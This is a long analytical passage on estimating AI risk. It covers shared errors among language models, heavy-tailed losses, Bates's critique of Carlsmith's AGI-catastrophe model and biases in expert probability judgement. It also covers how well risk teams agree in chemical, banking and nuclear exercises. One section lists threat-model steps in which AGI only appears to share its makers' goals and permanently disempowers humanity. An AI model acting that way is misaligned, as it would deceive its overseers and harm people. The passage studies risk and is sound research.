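Using different models would make failures independent only if the models made different mistakes. Several studies have tested this by giving many language models the same questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random picks among the three wrong answers would have matched 33% of the time.

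Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers slightly more often. The more accurate models also tended to share their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. As models improve, they may make fewer mistakes but share more of those that remain.

Taking a vote among several models helps less when they make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

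Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculates how many independent votes such a panel is worth. The formula divides the number of models, n, by 1 + (n − 1) × r, where r is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and the average correlation was 0.39:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2

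All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, compared with 99.99% if their errors had been independent. Some of the questions are ambiguous, and Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people. But according to Kohli, differences in question difficulty explain only about 7% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy.

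Knowing how often each pair of models fails together isn't enough to predict how often they all fail. Chen (2026), *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 provider families on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 models failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted only 2.3%. With so few shared failures, the true rate could be from 3% to 8%, but even 3% is above the prediction.

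Chen also found that, among 15 models on a mixture of tests, the average correlation between errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.46 across families. A company that spreads its systems over several providers would therefore reduce the dependence between them only modestly, at least for mistakes of this kind.

When models make the same mistake on a test, that is only limited evidence that the companies using them would lose money together. Every model in a test receives the same question, but two companies' invoice agents would cause losses together only if both received similar invoices. The companies may also have different safeguards. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* similarly argues that the same model error can produce different financial results for different insurers, because each has its own data and calculations.

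In hiring, the inputs are the same because one person applies to many employers. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for similar jobs. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank them, about 20% received none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for any of the jobs, so shared mistakes may not explain the whole difference.

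### When a few losses dominate the average

So far, each incident has cost exactly $2 million. Real losses vary, and if a few enormous ones make up most of the total, their average is very hard to estimate. Statisticians call such losses heavy-tailed. A simple example is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss is larger than x is

P(loss > x) = (m / x)^a

Here m is the smallest possible loss, and a determines how quickly larger losses become rare. If m is $200,000 and a is about 1.11, the average loss is $2 million, as in the original example. But half of all incidents cost less than $373,000, and the worst 1 in 1,000 account for half of the average.

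A company that pooled records of 100 such incidents would have a 37% chance of seeing none of the worst 1%. In that case, we would expect its records to average about $750,000, less than half the true figure. Collecting 100 times as much data would ordinarily reduce the error of an average by 90%, but here it would reduce it by only about 37%.

Small changes in a also have large effects:

| Value of a | Half of losses are below | Average loss |
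|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | $348,000 | $1.0 million |
| 1.11 | $373,000 | $2.0 million |
| 1.05 | $387,000 | $4.2 million |
| 1.00 | $400,000 | no finite average |

Typical incidents look almost the same in all four rows, so an analyst with a few dozen records could hardly tell which row applied. In the last row, the recorded average would tend to keep growing as more incidents came in.

A company can't lose more than it has. If losses are capped at $100 million, all four averages are between $0.8 million and $1.4 million. The cap makes the result much more stable, but the analyst has to choose it, and the average then leaves out any harm beyond the company's ruin. In *Modelling cyber risk*, Gilles Mawas, a risk expert at the bank BNP Paribas, raised a related objection, that "being reimbursed after you're dead is irrelevant", to relying on insurance for a loss of several billion euros.

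Nobody has enough records of AI losses to know how heavy their tail is. If it is heavy, errors in a sum of losses won't cancel in the way described earlier, because a single loss can outweigh all the others.

### Uncertainty in a model of AI catastrophe

In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Alex Bates tries to trace how uncertainty about individual steps affects the estimated risk of a catastrophe. The essay won a $25,000 third prize in a contest run by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Jason Schukraft notes in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (2023) that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning essays.

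Bates used a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a catastrophe happens only if several steps all occur. The essay assumes that somebody invents artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. It asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk for the probability of each step, given the steps before it:

| Step | Average answer |
|---|---|
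| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% |
| AGI that shares its makers' goals is much harder to build than AGI that only seems to | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| AGI gets the opportunity to do great damage | 85.1% |
| AGI permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 57.0% |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |
| All six steps | 18.7% |

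Bates then simulated 5,000 sets of answers by picking one respondent's answer to each question at random, and multiplied the six probabilities in each set. More than half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher.

Low results are common because a single low answer makes the whole product low. Five answers of 80% and one of 5% multiply to 1.6%, and raising the 80% answers to 100% would bring the result only to 5%. Bates argues that people overlook this when they use a single best guess for each step, and that they should plan separately for a world where the risk is low and one where it is high.

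To summarise the simulation in one number, Bates converted the results to odds and took their geometric mean, which came to 1.6%. Several readers objected, including Zach Stein-Perlman, who argued in a comment on Schukraft's announcement that the headline should have been the ordinary average, 9.7%. If a coin toss decides whether the risk of a disaster is 1% or 40%, the overall chance is 20.5%, the ordinary average, but the geometric mean of the odds gives only 7.6%. The ordinary average is therefore the right one for calculating an expected loss.

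The drop from 18.7% to about 9.7% came from a change in how the answers were averaged. Bates got 18.7% by combining the answers to each question with a geometric mean of odds, then multiplying the results. Multiplying the ordinary averages gives about 9.7%, the same as the simulation, because the average of the products equals the product of the averages when the answers for each step are drawn independently. Uncertainty about the steps spread out the simulated results but didn't lower their average.

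Jaime Sevilla, another commenter, defended the geometric mean of odds because it has performed best at combining people's forecasts of complex events. Sevilla thought the more serious mistake was to treat the answers to the six questions as independent. If an optimist gives every step a 20% chance and a pessimist gives every step 90%, their estimates of the total risk are 0.006% and 53%, which average 27%. Picking each answer at random from one of the two lowers the average to 2.8%, because most of the mixtures contain several of the optimist's low numbers.

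Bates acknowledged that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters", but thought that the correlations in the survey were too small to change the main conclusion. Keeping each respondent's six answers together gives these results:

| | Answers mixed between people | Each person's answers kept together |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| Ordinary average | 9.7% | 17.3% |

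All four numbers come from the same survey, and the largest is about 11 times the smallest. Sevilla would have used the geometric mean of odds to combine each person's total, which gives 2.3%, but also doubted that this kind of survey was strong evidence. Bates also considers its reliance on the survey a weakness, since the respondents could all be wrong in the same direction.

The model's structure is another source of doubt because, as Bates points out, it treats AGI as a single system, while people might build several. If ten AGIs each had an independent 1.6% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one would is 15%. If they shared all their flaws and met the same conditions, so that either all of them caused a catastrophe or none did, the chance would still be 1.6%.

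## How dividing the list changes the numbers

A company that has listed all its AI systems, and even every way each could fail, still has to divide the list into risks before anyone can estimate them. It could treat "an AI incident in customer service" as one risk, or split it by type of failure, by system or by the kind of customer harmed. In experiments, this choice often changes the total probability people assign, even when they are professionals. The total would stay the same if their probabilities followed the rules of arithmetic.

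Suppose an expert puts the chance of an AI incident in customer service next year at 5%. A colleague then asks the expert about five failures one at a time: the chatbot reveals a customer's data, promises a refund the company doesn't owe, gives dangerous advice, insults somebody, or stops working on a busy day. The expert gives each a 2% chance. If at most one can happen in a year, the chance of an incident is now 10%. At $2 million per incident, the expected annual loss has doubled from $100,000 to $200,000, although the expert has learned nothing new about the chatbot. If the five failures aren't the only possible ones, the total should be even higher.

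### The car that fails to start

*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978, reprinted 2012) reports the classic experiments on this. A fault tree is a diagram that divides a failure into its possible causes. The experiments used one for a car that fails to start, with branches for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, engine and vandalism, plus one for "all other problems". Participants estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch.

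Students who saw the full tree put about 8 failures under "all other problems" and a total of 39 under three of the named branches. A second group saw a tree without those three branches. The missing branches' failures now belonged under "all other problems", which should have risen to about 47, but the second group put only 14 there. A third group saw a tree without the other three named branches and put 23 failures under "all other problems", when it should have been 61.

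Experienced garage mechanics did better, but they still raised the "other" category only about half as much as they should have. Splitting one branch into two also made people think that cause was more important. The experiments compared the answers of people who saw different trees. They didn't check those answers against repair records, so they don't show which tree led to the most accurate estimates.

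A risk team that asks staff how much its scenario list leaves out will therefore probably get an answer that is too low. Kaplan and Garrick's category for unlisted scenarios has the same weakness if someone estimates its probability by looking at the list.

### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed an explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). In their account, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Each description has a certain "support", which is the strength of the evidence for it that a person has in mind. The judged probability of A rather than B is

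P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s is the support. The theory adds a rule about breaking a description into parts, which Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, state for a hypothesis H that consists of H₁ and H₂:

s(H) ≤ s(H₁ or H₂) ≤ s(H₁) + s(H₂)

A broad description has the least support, a single question that names its parts has at least as much, and the parts judged separately have the most in total. Naming a part can remind people of something they had overlooked, or make them pay more attention to something they already had in mind.

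In the customer service example, "no incident" might have a support of 95 and "an AI incident" a support of 5, so the estimated probability of an incident is 5 / (5 + 95) = 5%. If each of the five failures has a support of 2, naming all five in a single question would give an estimate between 5% and 10 / (10 + 95) = 9.5%.

Doctors behave much as the theory predicts. For *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues described a woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors. Half of them gave probabilities for two diagnoses and for "none of the above", which got 50% on average. The others had three more diagnoses on their list. Those three and "none of the above" should also have totalled 50% on average, but they totalled 69%. Gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, got an average of 31% from the first group and 16% from the second.

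Another 52 doctors considered a man who had just had a heart attack. Each judged only one of four outcomes: that he would die in hospital, die within a year, live for one to ten years, or live longer than that. The averages were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which add up to 164%. In contrast, one group of medical students judged the chance that he would survive his hospital stay, and another group judged the chance that he would die there. Those two averages added up to 99%. So the excess appears when the alternative contains several possibilities that the question doesn't name, and not for every outcome people are asked about.

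The wording also changed what students recommended. Redelmeier and colleagues told 148 of them about a patient with a fever and a headache. Among those who read a sentence mentioning five possible diagnoses, 32% recommended a brain scan, compared with 20% of those whose sentence mentioned only sinusitis. A risk committee might similarly buy different safeguards depending on which failures its report lists.

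Evidence that fits every option can push the total further above 100%. Koehler and colleagues told 115 people that a student was studying one of four social sciences, and asked how likely each subject was, given one course the student had taken. The four probabilities should have added up to 100%, yet all but seven participants gave a higher total. The total was higher when the course was statistics, which fits all four subjects, than when it was physics, which fits none of them well. An investigator judging the possible causes of an AI incident one by one could make the same mistake after reading an alarming report that makes every cause look more plausible.

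Some psychologists prefer a different explanation, in which people do follow probability theory but make random errors when they recall past cases. If each recalled case has a chance d of being miscounted, then an event with a remembered frequency P gets an average estimate of

(1 − 2d) × P + d

The expert adds the extra d once when answering one broad question and five times when answering five narrow ones. A d of 1.25% and a P of about 3.8% would produce both the expert's 5% for the whole and the 10% total for the parts.

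If the list reminded the expert of forgotten failures, 10% is probably the better estimate. If the difference comes from random error, both numbers are too high.

### The pull towards equal shares

Craig Fox and Robert Clemen found that people are also biased towards giving every category on a list the same probability. In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), they suggest that people start from equal shares and then adjust too little for what they know. The effect was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

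The wording of a question can change how people divide up the possibilities. People asked whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week tend to think of two possibilities, which suggests a probability of 1/2, while people asked how likely it is that the hottest day will be Sunday tend to think of seven, which suggests 1/7. Fox and Rottenstreich reported this in 2003, and Ding and Feldman have since repeated four of the studies with 603 Americans. According to Espinosa (2025), in *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing*, one effect was consistent with the original size, seven were in the same direction but weaker, and two were indistinguishable from zero.

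Fox and Clemen's result may also help explain the car experiments. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible explanations: people don't think of the missing causes, they are unsure which causes each category covers, or the cover story affects how much they trust the tree. Fox and Clemen argue that forgetting and ambiguity can't fully account for the tendency towards equal shares. If they are right, experts' estimates would still depend on how the list is divided, even if the experts were reminded of everything they might have forgotten.

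*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models a judgement as a mixture of the person's evidence and an equal share for each category. Suppose an expert's evidence suggests that 10% of AI incidents will be data leaks, and the equal share has a weight of 30%. With n categories, the expert's answer will be 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 / n:

| Categories on the list | Judged share of data leaks |
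|---|---|
| 2 (data leaks, everything else) | 22% |
| 5 | 13% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 20 | 8.5% |

The weight is invented, but any positive weight has a similar effect. A security team that lists nine categories of attack and one of biased decisions will push the estimates towards attacks before anyone has answered a question.

FAIR's ranges probably don't solve the problem. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports that when untrained people gave a lower and an upper probability, the number of categories still influenced their answers.

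### When breaking up a question helps

Despite these results, breaking up a question can make the answer much more accurate, depending on what people are estimating. In *Judgmental Decomposition* (1994), Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong compared direct estimates of quantities with estimates that people built by multiplying estimates of their parts. When they reanalysed two earlier studies, they found that breaking up the question improved accuracy on nine problems whose answers were extreme and very uncertain, but not on six others. They then gave ten problems to 280 people and found the same pattern. On the more ordinary problems, breaking up the question often made the answers worse.

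That makes sense for a question such as how many times a company's employees will paste text into chatbots in a year. Few people have a feel for a number like 50,000, but they may have a fair idea of how many colleagues use a chatbot and how often. But when the question is how likely a particular safeguard is to fail, an expert may be able to judge the overall chance about as well as its parts.

MacGregor and Armstrong studied multiplication, whereas a fault tree is a list of alternatives whose probabilities add up. Dividing an event into alternatives tends to raise its estimated probability, while dividing it into required steps tends to lower it. Suppose people won't give a probability below 1% or above 99%. If an analyst asks them about 100 independent routes to a disaster, the combined probability will be at least 63%, but if the analyst asks about 100 steps that must all happen, it will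 be at most 37%. Carlsmith's model of AI catastrophe is a chain of steps, so a survey that listed ways for the catastrophe to happen might well have produced a higher total from the same respondents.

### Whether AI risk experts should estimate each step

The ransomware model by Murray and colleagues combines experts' answers to many narrow questions about the steps of an attack. One critic of the approach thinks cybersecurity experts would give a better estimate if somebody described the AI to them in detail and asked directly for the annual damage.

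The critic's main objection is that multiplying fixed factors leaves out how people react. If attacks became very profitable, many more criminals would attempt them. If companies were losing a lot of money, they would improve their defences, and governments might step in. An expert can take all this into account when asked for the final figure, but not when asked only about one step.

The modellers reply that experts found narrow questions easier to reason about. They refer to a textbook, *Uncertain Judgements*, which cites studies from 1988 to 1996 in which more detailed questions led to better estimates. They acknowledge that these studies are old and may not apply to their kind of model. They also worry that experts who are asked for a total will each imagine a different attack. And a company couldn't work out from a single total which part of the attack contributes most to the risk, which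 it needs to know when choosing a defence.

The modellers also found it easier to get experts to agree on narrow questions. The critic considers this a bad reason to prefer narrow questions, because experts who agree about every step but disagree about the total must disagree with how the model combines the steps, and the published figure doesn't show that disagreement. The modellers answer that some experts disagree about the total only because they interpret the question differently. Both could be right, and a study could test this by showing experts the combined total and asking those who reject it which assumption they would change.

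MacGregor and Armstrong's results give each side some support. People estimate large, very uncertain quantities better in pieces, and the total damage from a type of cybercrime is such a quantity. The probability that an attack succeeds is often not extreme, so there is less reason to expect that dividing it into many steps will improve the estimate. But the problems MacGregor and Armstrong used had fixed answers that didn't depend on how criminals and defenders would respond to each other.

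Nobody has yet run the comparison for this model. The modellers would like to collect both kinds of estimate and use the direct ones to find where their division is unrealistic, but they lack the time and the money to pay the experts. Estimating one scenario with human experts cost them about $10,000 and took eight weeks.

### Reducing the effect

Redelmeier and colleagues recommend comparing possibilities that are about equally specific, instead of comparing one named possibility with an unspecified remainder. For the chatbot, that means comparing "reveals a customer's data" with the other four failures, not with "anything else". According to *Support Theory*, the excess is smaller when people judge frequencies rather than probabilities, so a company could also ask how many of 1,000 similar chatbots would have an incident in a year.

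Another method subtracts one answer from another. In the model of equal shares, every yes-or-no question has two categories, so the pull adds the same amount to each answer, which is 15 percentage points with the 30% weight from before. An expert might give a 22% chance that the next incident will be a data leak, and a 43% chance that it will be either a data leak or a wrongly promised refund. Subtracting cancels the 15 points, so the difference of 21 points reflects only the expert's evidence about refunds. That evidence has a weight of only 70%, so the analyst still has to divide the difference by 0.7, which gives 30%. *Interior Additivity* reports preliminary evidence that a method based on this property reduces the effect of the categories.

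Analysts can also try to correct answers afterwards. *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys* presents a model that estimates how far each answer was pulled towards equal shares and towards the expert's earlier answers. The pull towards earlier answers may matter for the ransomware study, in which each expert answered questions about the same factor at five levels of AI ability.

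Giving all experts the same list makes their answers easy to combine. But *Combining the Opinions of Experts Who Partition Events Differently* warns that experts may give less informative probabilities when they have to use categories that don't match how they think about the problem. It offers a way to combine their answers without imposing a common list.

The simplest check is to estimate the same risk under two divisions and have the expert reconcile the results. The expert who gave 5% for customer service and 10% for the five failures should ask why the numbers differ rather than average them to 7.5%. The expert might realise that the 5% left out dangerous advice and wrongly promised refunds, and keep each at 2%. For the other three failures, 2% may only have been the smallest number that felt natural, and the expert might lower each to 1%. The revised total would then be 7%, or an expected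 loss of $140,000 a year. The company should report the original 5% and 10% beside it, since the same expert gave both answers about the same chatbot.

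## What happens when several teams assess the same known system

Engineers and regulators have tested whether risk estimates are reproducible by giving independent teams the same fully described system and comparing their figures. Every team starts with the same inventory, so a missing system can't explain why their figures differ. The best-documented of these exercises come from chemical plants, banks and nuclear power stations.

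### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

Between 1998 and 2001, seven teams analysed the risks of one ammonia storage plant for the European Union's ASSURANCE project. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports the results. Ammonia, which is toxic, arrives at the plant by ship, truck and pipeline. The plant has one refrigerated tank that holds 15,000 tonnes and ten pressurised tanks that hold up to 100 tonnes each.

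The teams came from consultancies, research institutes, a university and a safety regulator. They received the same documents, could visit the site, and saw the answers to each other's questions. Each team then searched for hazards with its own methods. Their lists differed substantially in detail, but every team found the most important hazards. To make the numbers comparable, the teams agreed on 11 common scenarios, such as the rupture of a particular pipe.

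Six of the teams estimated how often each scenario would happen. For seven of the 11 scenarios, the highest estimate was more than 100 times the lowest. The teams disagreed most about the arm that connects a truck to the plant's pipes. One team expected it to break or come loose about once in 270 years, and another about once in seven million years.

### Facts that somebody could have looked up

Part of the disagreement came from different assumptions about the length of pipe and its hours of use. For a 10-inch pipe, two teams used almost the same failure rate, about one rupture a year for every 10 million metres of pipe. But one team assumed that the scenario covered 100 metres of pipe in use for 20 hours a year, and the other assumed 800 metres in use all year, so their estimates differed by a factor of 3,500.

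Both teams knew that the pipe existed, and somebody at the plant could have told them how long it was and how often it was in use. Lauridsen and colleagues treat such differences as flaws in the exercise, which gave the teams little contact with the staff and described some scenarios ambiguously. They therefore fixed the pipe lengths, hours of use and numbers of deliveries, and the teams recalculated. The table shows how many times higher the highest estimate was than the lowest:

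| Event | First round | After fixing lengths and usage |
|---|---|---|
| 10-inch pipe ruptures | 20,000 | 6 |
| 4-inch pipe from a pressurised tank ruptures | 6,800 | 44 |
| 20-inch pipe ruptures | 100 | 15 |
| Pressurised tank ruptures | 26 | 33 |
| Ship's tank ruptures | 250 | 250 |
| Ship's loading arm breaks or disconnects | 1,400 | 620 |
| Truck's loading arm breaks or disconnects | 25,000 | 14,000 |
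| Truck's tank ruptures | 150 | 3,100 |

Across all 11 scenarios, the median gap between the teams' estimates fell from about 150-fold to 44-fold, mostly because their estimates for the pipes moved closer together. The gap for the truck's tank grew because one team raised its estimate more than 600-fold.

The remaining differences came from choices that the teams couldn't settle by checking plant records. The teams used different databases of equipment failures, and some took different numbers from the same database. They included different causes of failure. Only some multiplied the standard rates by a factor for vibration and corrosion.

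The truck's loading arm shows how dividing a scenario changes its estimate. One team split the failure into four causes: the arm breaks, the truck moves by accident, a flange is defective, or somebody connects the flanges badly. Failure data existed only for the first cause, so the team guessed the other three, and the guesses made up most of its total. Without that team, the highest estimate would have been 40 times the lowest instead of 14,000 times. The other teams may have left out something important, so the difference doesn't show that this team was wrong.

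These results partly support the argument for visibility. Suppose two teams both believe that the manufacturer's invoice agent mishandles one payment in 100,000. A team that counts all 50,000 payments a year will expect an error every two years, while a team that counts only the 2,000 largest will expect one every fifty years. Telemetry that records the number of payments and a clear statement of which ones count would remove that difference, but they would not settle a disagreement about the error rate.

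### Agreement about which scenarios are likely

The teams agreed much more on the ranking of the scenarios than on their frequencies. In the first round, four of the six teams that used probabilities ranked failure of the ship's loading arm as the most likely scenario. After the recalculation, all six did, although their estimates of its frequency still differed by a factor of about 600.

Lauridsen and colleagues also report full agreement that the rupture of a truck's tank was the least likely scenario, but their own figures show that one team had given the 10-inch pipe an even lower frequency. After the recalculation, only four of the six teams ranked the truck's tank last. The teams also agreed less about the middle of the list, with one ranking the rupture of a pressurised tank second most likely and another ranking it second least likely.

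The seventh team did not use probabilities. It counted how many independent failures each scenario required and ranked those needing fewer as more likely. This team put the rupture of a truck's tank among the most likely scenarios and the failure of the ship's loading arm among the least likely, nearly the reverse of what the others found. Lauridsen and colleagues explain that this method counts safety barriers but does not account for how strong each one is. The other six teams therefore agreed partly because they used the same general approach.

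One team gave the highest frequency for nine of the 11 scenarios in the first round and for seven in the second. If a company hired only that team, the errors in its estimates would probably go in the same direction, so they wouldn't cancel when the company added them up. Without this team, the median gap in the second round would be about 21-fold instead of 44-fold.

### What the teams' own ranges left out

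A company that hires one team can't see how far other teams would have disagreed, and the range around that team's estimate may understate the disagreement. Lauridsen and colleagues cite an earlier European exercise on the reliability of engineering systems in which individual teams gave error ranges significantly narrower than the spread of best estimates between teams.

This can happen even if each team is careful. A team's range usually covers doubt about the numbers in its own model (parameter uncertainty), but not the chance that another competent team would have chosen a different database, drawn the boundary of the system elsewhere or interpreted the scenario differently. Lauridsen and colleagues call this "operational" uncertainty and distinguish it from gaps in scientific knowledge. They thought the physical processes were mostly well understood, but that the analyst's judgement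 still significantly affected the results.

The teams estimated how far a dangerous concentration of ammonia would spread after a "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank, but they interpreted that phrase differently. Some assumed that the whole contents would escape into the air at once. Others assumed that the inner steel tank would fail but the concrete wall around it would hold the liquid. One team assumed a hole covering 40% of the roof. Lauridsen and colleagues rated the definition of the scenario as the most important source of uncertainty they compared.

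For other accidents, scientists had not yet settled the answer. For a ruptured ship's tank that spilled ammonia onto water, the teams' estimates of how much would evaporate ranged from 8% to 60%. For unfavourable weather, their estimates of how far a concentration lethal to 1% of people would reach ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres.

The overall results differed less than some of the inputs. Five teams produced comparable maps of the places where a person would have a one in a million chance per year of being killed by an accident at the plant. Depending on the team, the average radius of this zone ranged from 820 to 1,676 metres, a factor of two. For a risk of one in 100,000, it ranged from 125 to 1,310 metres, a factor of ten. How much the disagreement affected a planner's decision would therefore depend on which risk limit the country used.

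Every team that calculated the risk of accidents with many deaths found that it exceeded the Dutch limit. However, the organisers had invented a dense population close to the plant to bring out differences between the teams. The risk was far above the limit, so the teams could agree that it exceeded the limit without agreeing on its size.

### A hydrogen station with two colours

A later European exercise gave nine organisations from seven countries the design of an imaginary hydrogen filling station surrounded by homes, shops and a school. *Benchmark Exercise on Risk Assessment Methods*, by Ham, Marangon and colleagues, reports that the participants' methods and results differed so much that the organisers could hardly compare them. The organisers added a second stage in which every participant calculated the consequences of the same few leaks.

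Two groups used a risk matrix, the coloured grid of likelihood and severity that many companies also use for AI. One group put more than 20 scenarios in the red area, and the other put all of its scenarios in the green area, where the risk is acceptable. Part of the difference arose because the groups had drawn the boundaries between their categories in different places. A company that compares red and green ratings from two departments could have the same problem, even if the departments agree about every system.

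The participants also had to estimate the probability that leaking hydrogen would not ignite, and their estimates ranged from 0% to 85%. Three organisations cited some of the same background documents for this number, but one used 0%, another 50% to 70%, and the third 76%. Ham and colleagues concluded that researchers did not yet understand hydrogen ignition well enough.

### Banks with identical portfolios

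Banks must hold capital against losses on their trading, and regulators let some of them calculate the amount with their own models. A common measure is value at risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should have only a 1% chance of exceeding over a given period, such as ten days. Regulators check these models by asking many banks to assess the same imaginary portfolio. The inventory is about as complete as possible, because it lists every contract and its terms.

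The Basel Committee sets international standards for bank regulation. Its *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) describes a test in which 17 large banks from nine countries assessed the same portfolios. For the largest portfolio, the banks' models implied capital requirements between €6.3 million and €19.7 million. For the two most diversified portfolios, the standard deviation was 24% to 30% of the average, depending on the portfolio and the multipliers regulators applied to the models' results.

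The committee then tested how much of the disagreement about VaR came from three modelling choices: how many years of market data a bank used, how it converted one-day losses to ten-day losses, and how it calculated the 1% threshold. Removing the differences in these choices reduced the variation by about a third. The rest came from an earlier step, where banks reached different figures for what the same contracts would have gained or lost on past days.

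The banks also disagreed about how far the risks in the portfolio would offset one another. For VaR on the largest portfolio, their estimates of how much combining the positions reduced the risk ranged from 60% to 87%. A bank at one end would keep 40% of the summed risks and a bank at the other only 13%, a threefold difference. A company makes the same kind of judgement when it decides whether its 100 AI systems fail independently.

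The disagreement was often wider for single positions than for diversified portfolios, and it typically grew when the positions were complex. The published figures may understate the disagreement, because the committee asked banks to confirm or correct results that looked wrong and removed any that they could neither confirm nor correct. Most users of an AI risk figure have no similar process for catching errors.

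The European Banking Authority (EBA) still runs these exercises every year. The EBA's *Results from the 2025 Market Risk Benchmarking Exercise* (2026) covers 43 banks in 13 countries. It measures disagreement from the quartiles, the values that cut off the lowest and highest quarters of the banks' answers:

dispersion = (upper quartile − lower quartile) / (upper quartile + lower quartile)

This measure ignores the most extreme banks, so it isn't directly comparable with the Basel Committee's figures. The last column converts it into a ratio:

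| What the banks estimated | Dispersion, 2020 | Dispersion, 2025 | Upper quartile divided by lower, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaR | 18% | 14% | 1.3 |
| VaR in a period of market stress | 29% | 27% | 1.7 |
| Losses from defaults and downgrades | 49% | 43% | 2.5 |

Disagreement about VaR has risen and fallen since 2020, but in every exercise the banks have agreed most about VaR and least about defaults and downgrades.

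In the 2024 exercise, banks disagreed about the current value of some simple currency contracts, mainly because of confusion over how to record one type. The average dispersion was 19%, and it fell to 3% after the EBA clarified how to record that type. As with the pipe lengths, a precise description removed most of the disagreement, but it couldn't do the same for defaults, where the banks had to make assumptions about rare events.

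### Nuclear operators in a simulator

The bank and ammonia exercises compared the teams' estimates only with each other. The NRC's *International HRA Empirical Study* also compared teams' estimates with what nuclear operators did. It tested human reliability analysis (HRA), which estimates how likely people are to make a mistake at a critical moment. HRA is more like estimating an AI agent's behaviour than calculating how a pipe fails is, because operators interpret information and choose what to do.

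Fourteen crews of licensed operators handled simulated emergencies at a laboratory in Halden, Norway. Thirteen teams of analysts estimated how likely a crew was to fail at each task, without knowing how the crews had done. The analysts had very detailed descriptions of the emergencies and strict definitions of failure.

The teams' estimates still varied widely. *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* (2016) reports that, after leaving out the highest and lowest estimates for each task, the rest differed by a factor of about 30 to 100 in emergencies with a leak in a steam generator. The factor was about ten in emergencies where the water supply to the steam generators failed.

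Many analysts also set the failure probabilities for the hardest tasks too low to fit the crews' results. In one emergency, a steam generator leaked while the instruments that normally detect the leak's radiation were not working, and half of the crews failed to identify and isolate the generator as required. According to the NRC, some analysts had recognised the difficulties but didn't raise their probabilities enough. Others paid too little attention to how crews would work out what was happening.

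The estimates were not reliable even as a ranking. The NRC found that in many cases the analysts' probabilities didn't rank the tasks by how difficult they had been for the crews. The ammonia teams' agreement about the most likely accident may therefore not carry over to systems whose failures depend on decisions. Whether a ranking is useful for setting priorities is a separate question, since a company may only need to know which few risks are largest.

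Unlike in the ammonia exercise, no method gave consistently high or low estimates. That would help errors cancel when estimates are added, but it also means a company can't ensure its estimates are cautious by choosing a method known for high ones. The NRC warns regulators against assuming that any method always errs on the high side.

The analysts had seen results for the leaks before they assessed the loss of water, so feedback may have brought their later estimates closer together. But *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* gives other possible reasons. The later emergencies involved one task with different deadlines instead of a series of different tasks, and many teams used the same model for the link between one failure and the next.

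### Agreement can be wrong

That last model illustrates why reproducibility isn't accuracy. If operators can't restore the water supply, they can cool the reactor by pumping in water and opening relief valves. Some crews missed the first deadline for starting this. Many analysts assumed a crew that had failed once would be more likely to fail again, and none allowed for the opposite. Every crew that missed the first deadline started the cooling in time to prevent damage to the reactor core. The extra time and new information apparently helped them more than the earlier failure hurt them.

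The NRC supported a US follow-up study with participants from five countries. Nine teams estimated, among other things, how likely a crew was to start emergency cooling too late if the reactor shut down automatically before they shut it down themselves. Eight of the nine estimates were within a factor of ten of each other, and two were identical. But all four crews in the simulator shut the reactor down themselves, so nobody observed the situation these estimates were about.

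In the same study, every team identified the same task as the easiest, but their estimates of its failure probability differed by a factor of about 1,000, the widest disagreement on any task. For the easiest tasks, the simulator runs could hardly show which team was right, because zero failures among 14 crews is compatible with a true failure rate of 5% or of one in 1,000.

Regulators can also produce agreement by prescribing the calculation. The EBA's summary of its annual exercises (2026) reports an average dispersion of only 8% for one standard formula that many banks must apply. The banks agree because they use the same formula and factors, so they would agree just as closely if those factors were wrong. The Basel Committee considers some diversity between models desirable, because financial markets could become less stable if all banks measured risk the same way.

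Some estimates may be accurate even when the teams disagree. If six teams give frequencies that differ by up to a factor of 44, the highest and lowest can't both be close to the truth, but one in the middle may be quite accurate. A reader who sees only the six numbers can't tell whether any of them is.

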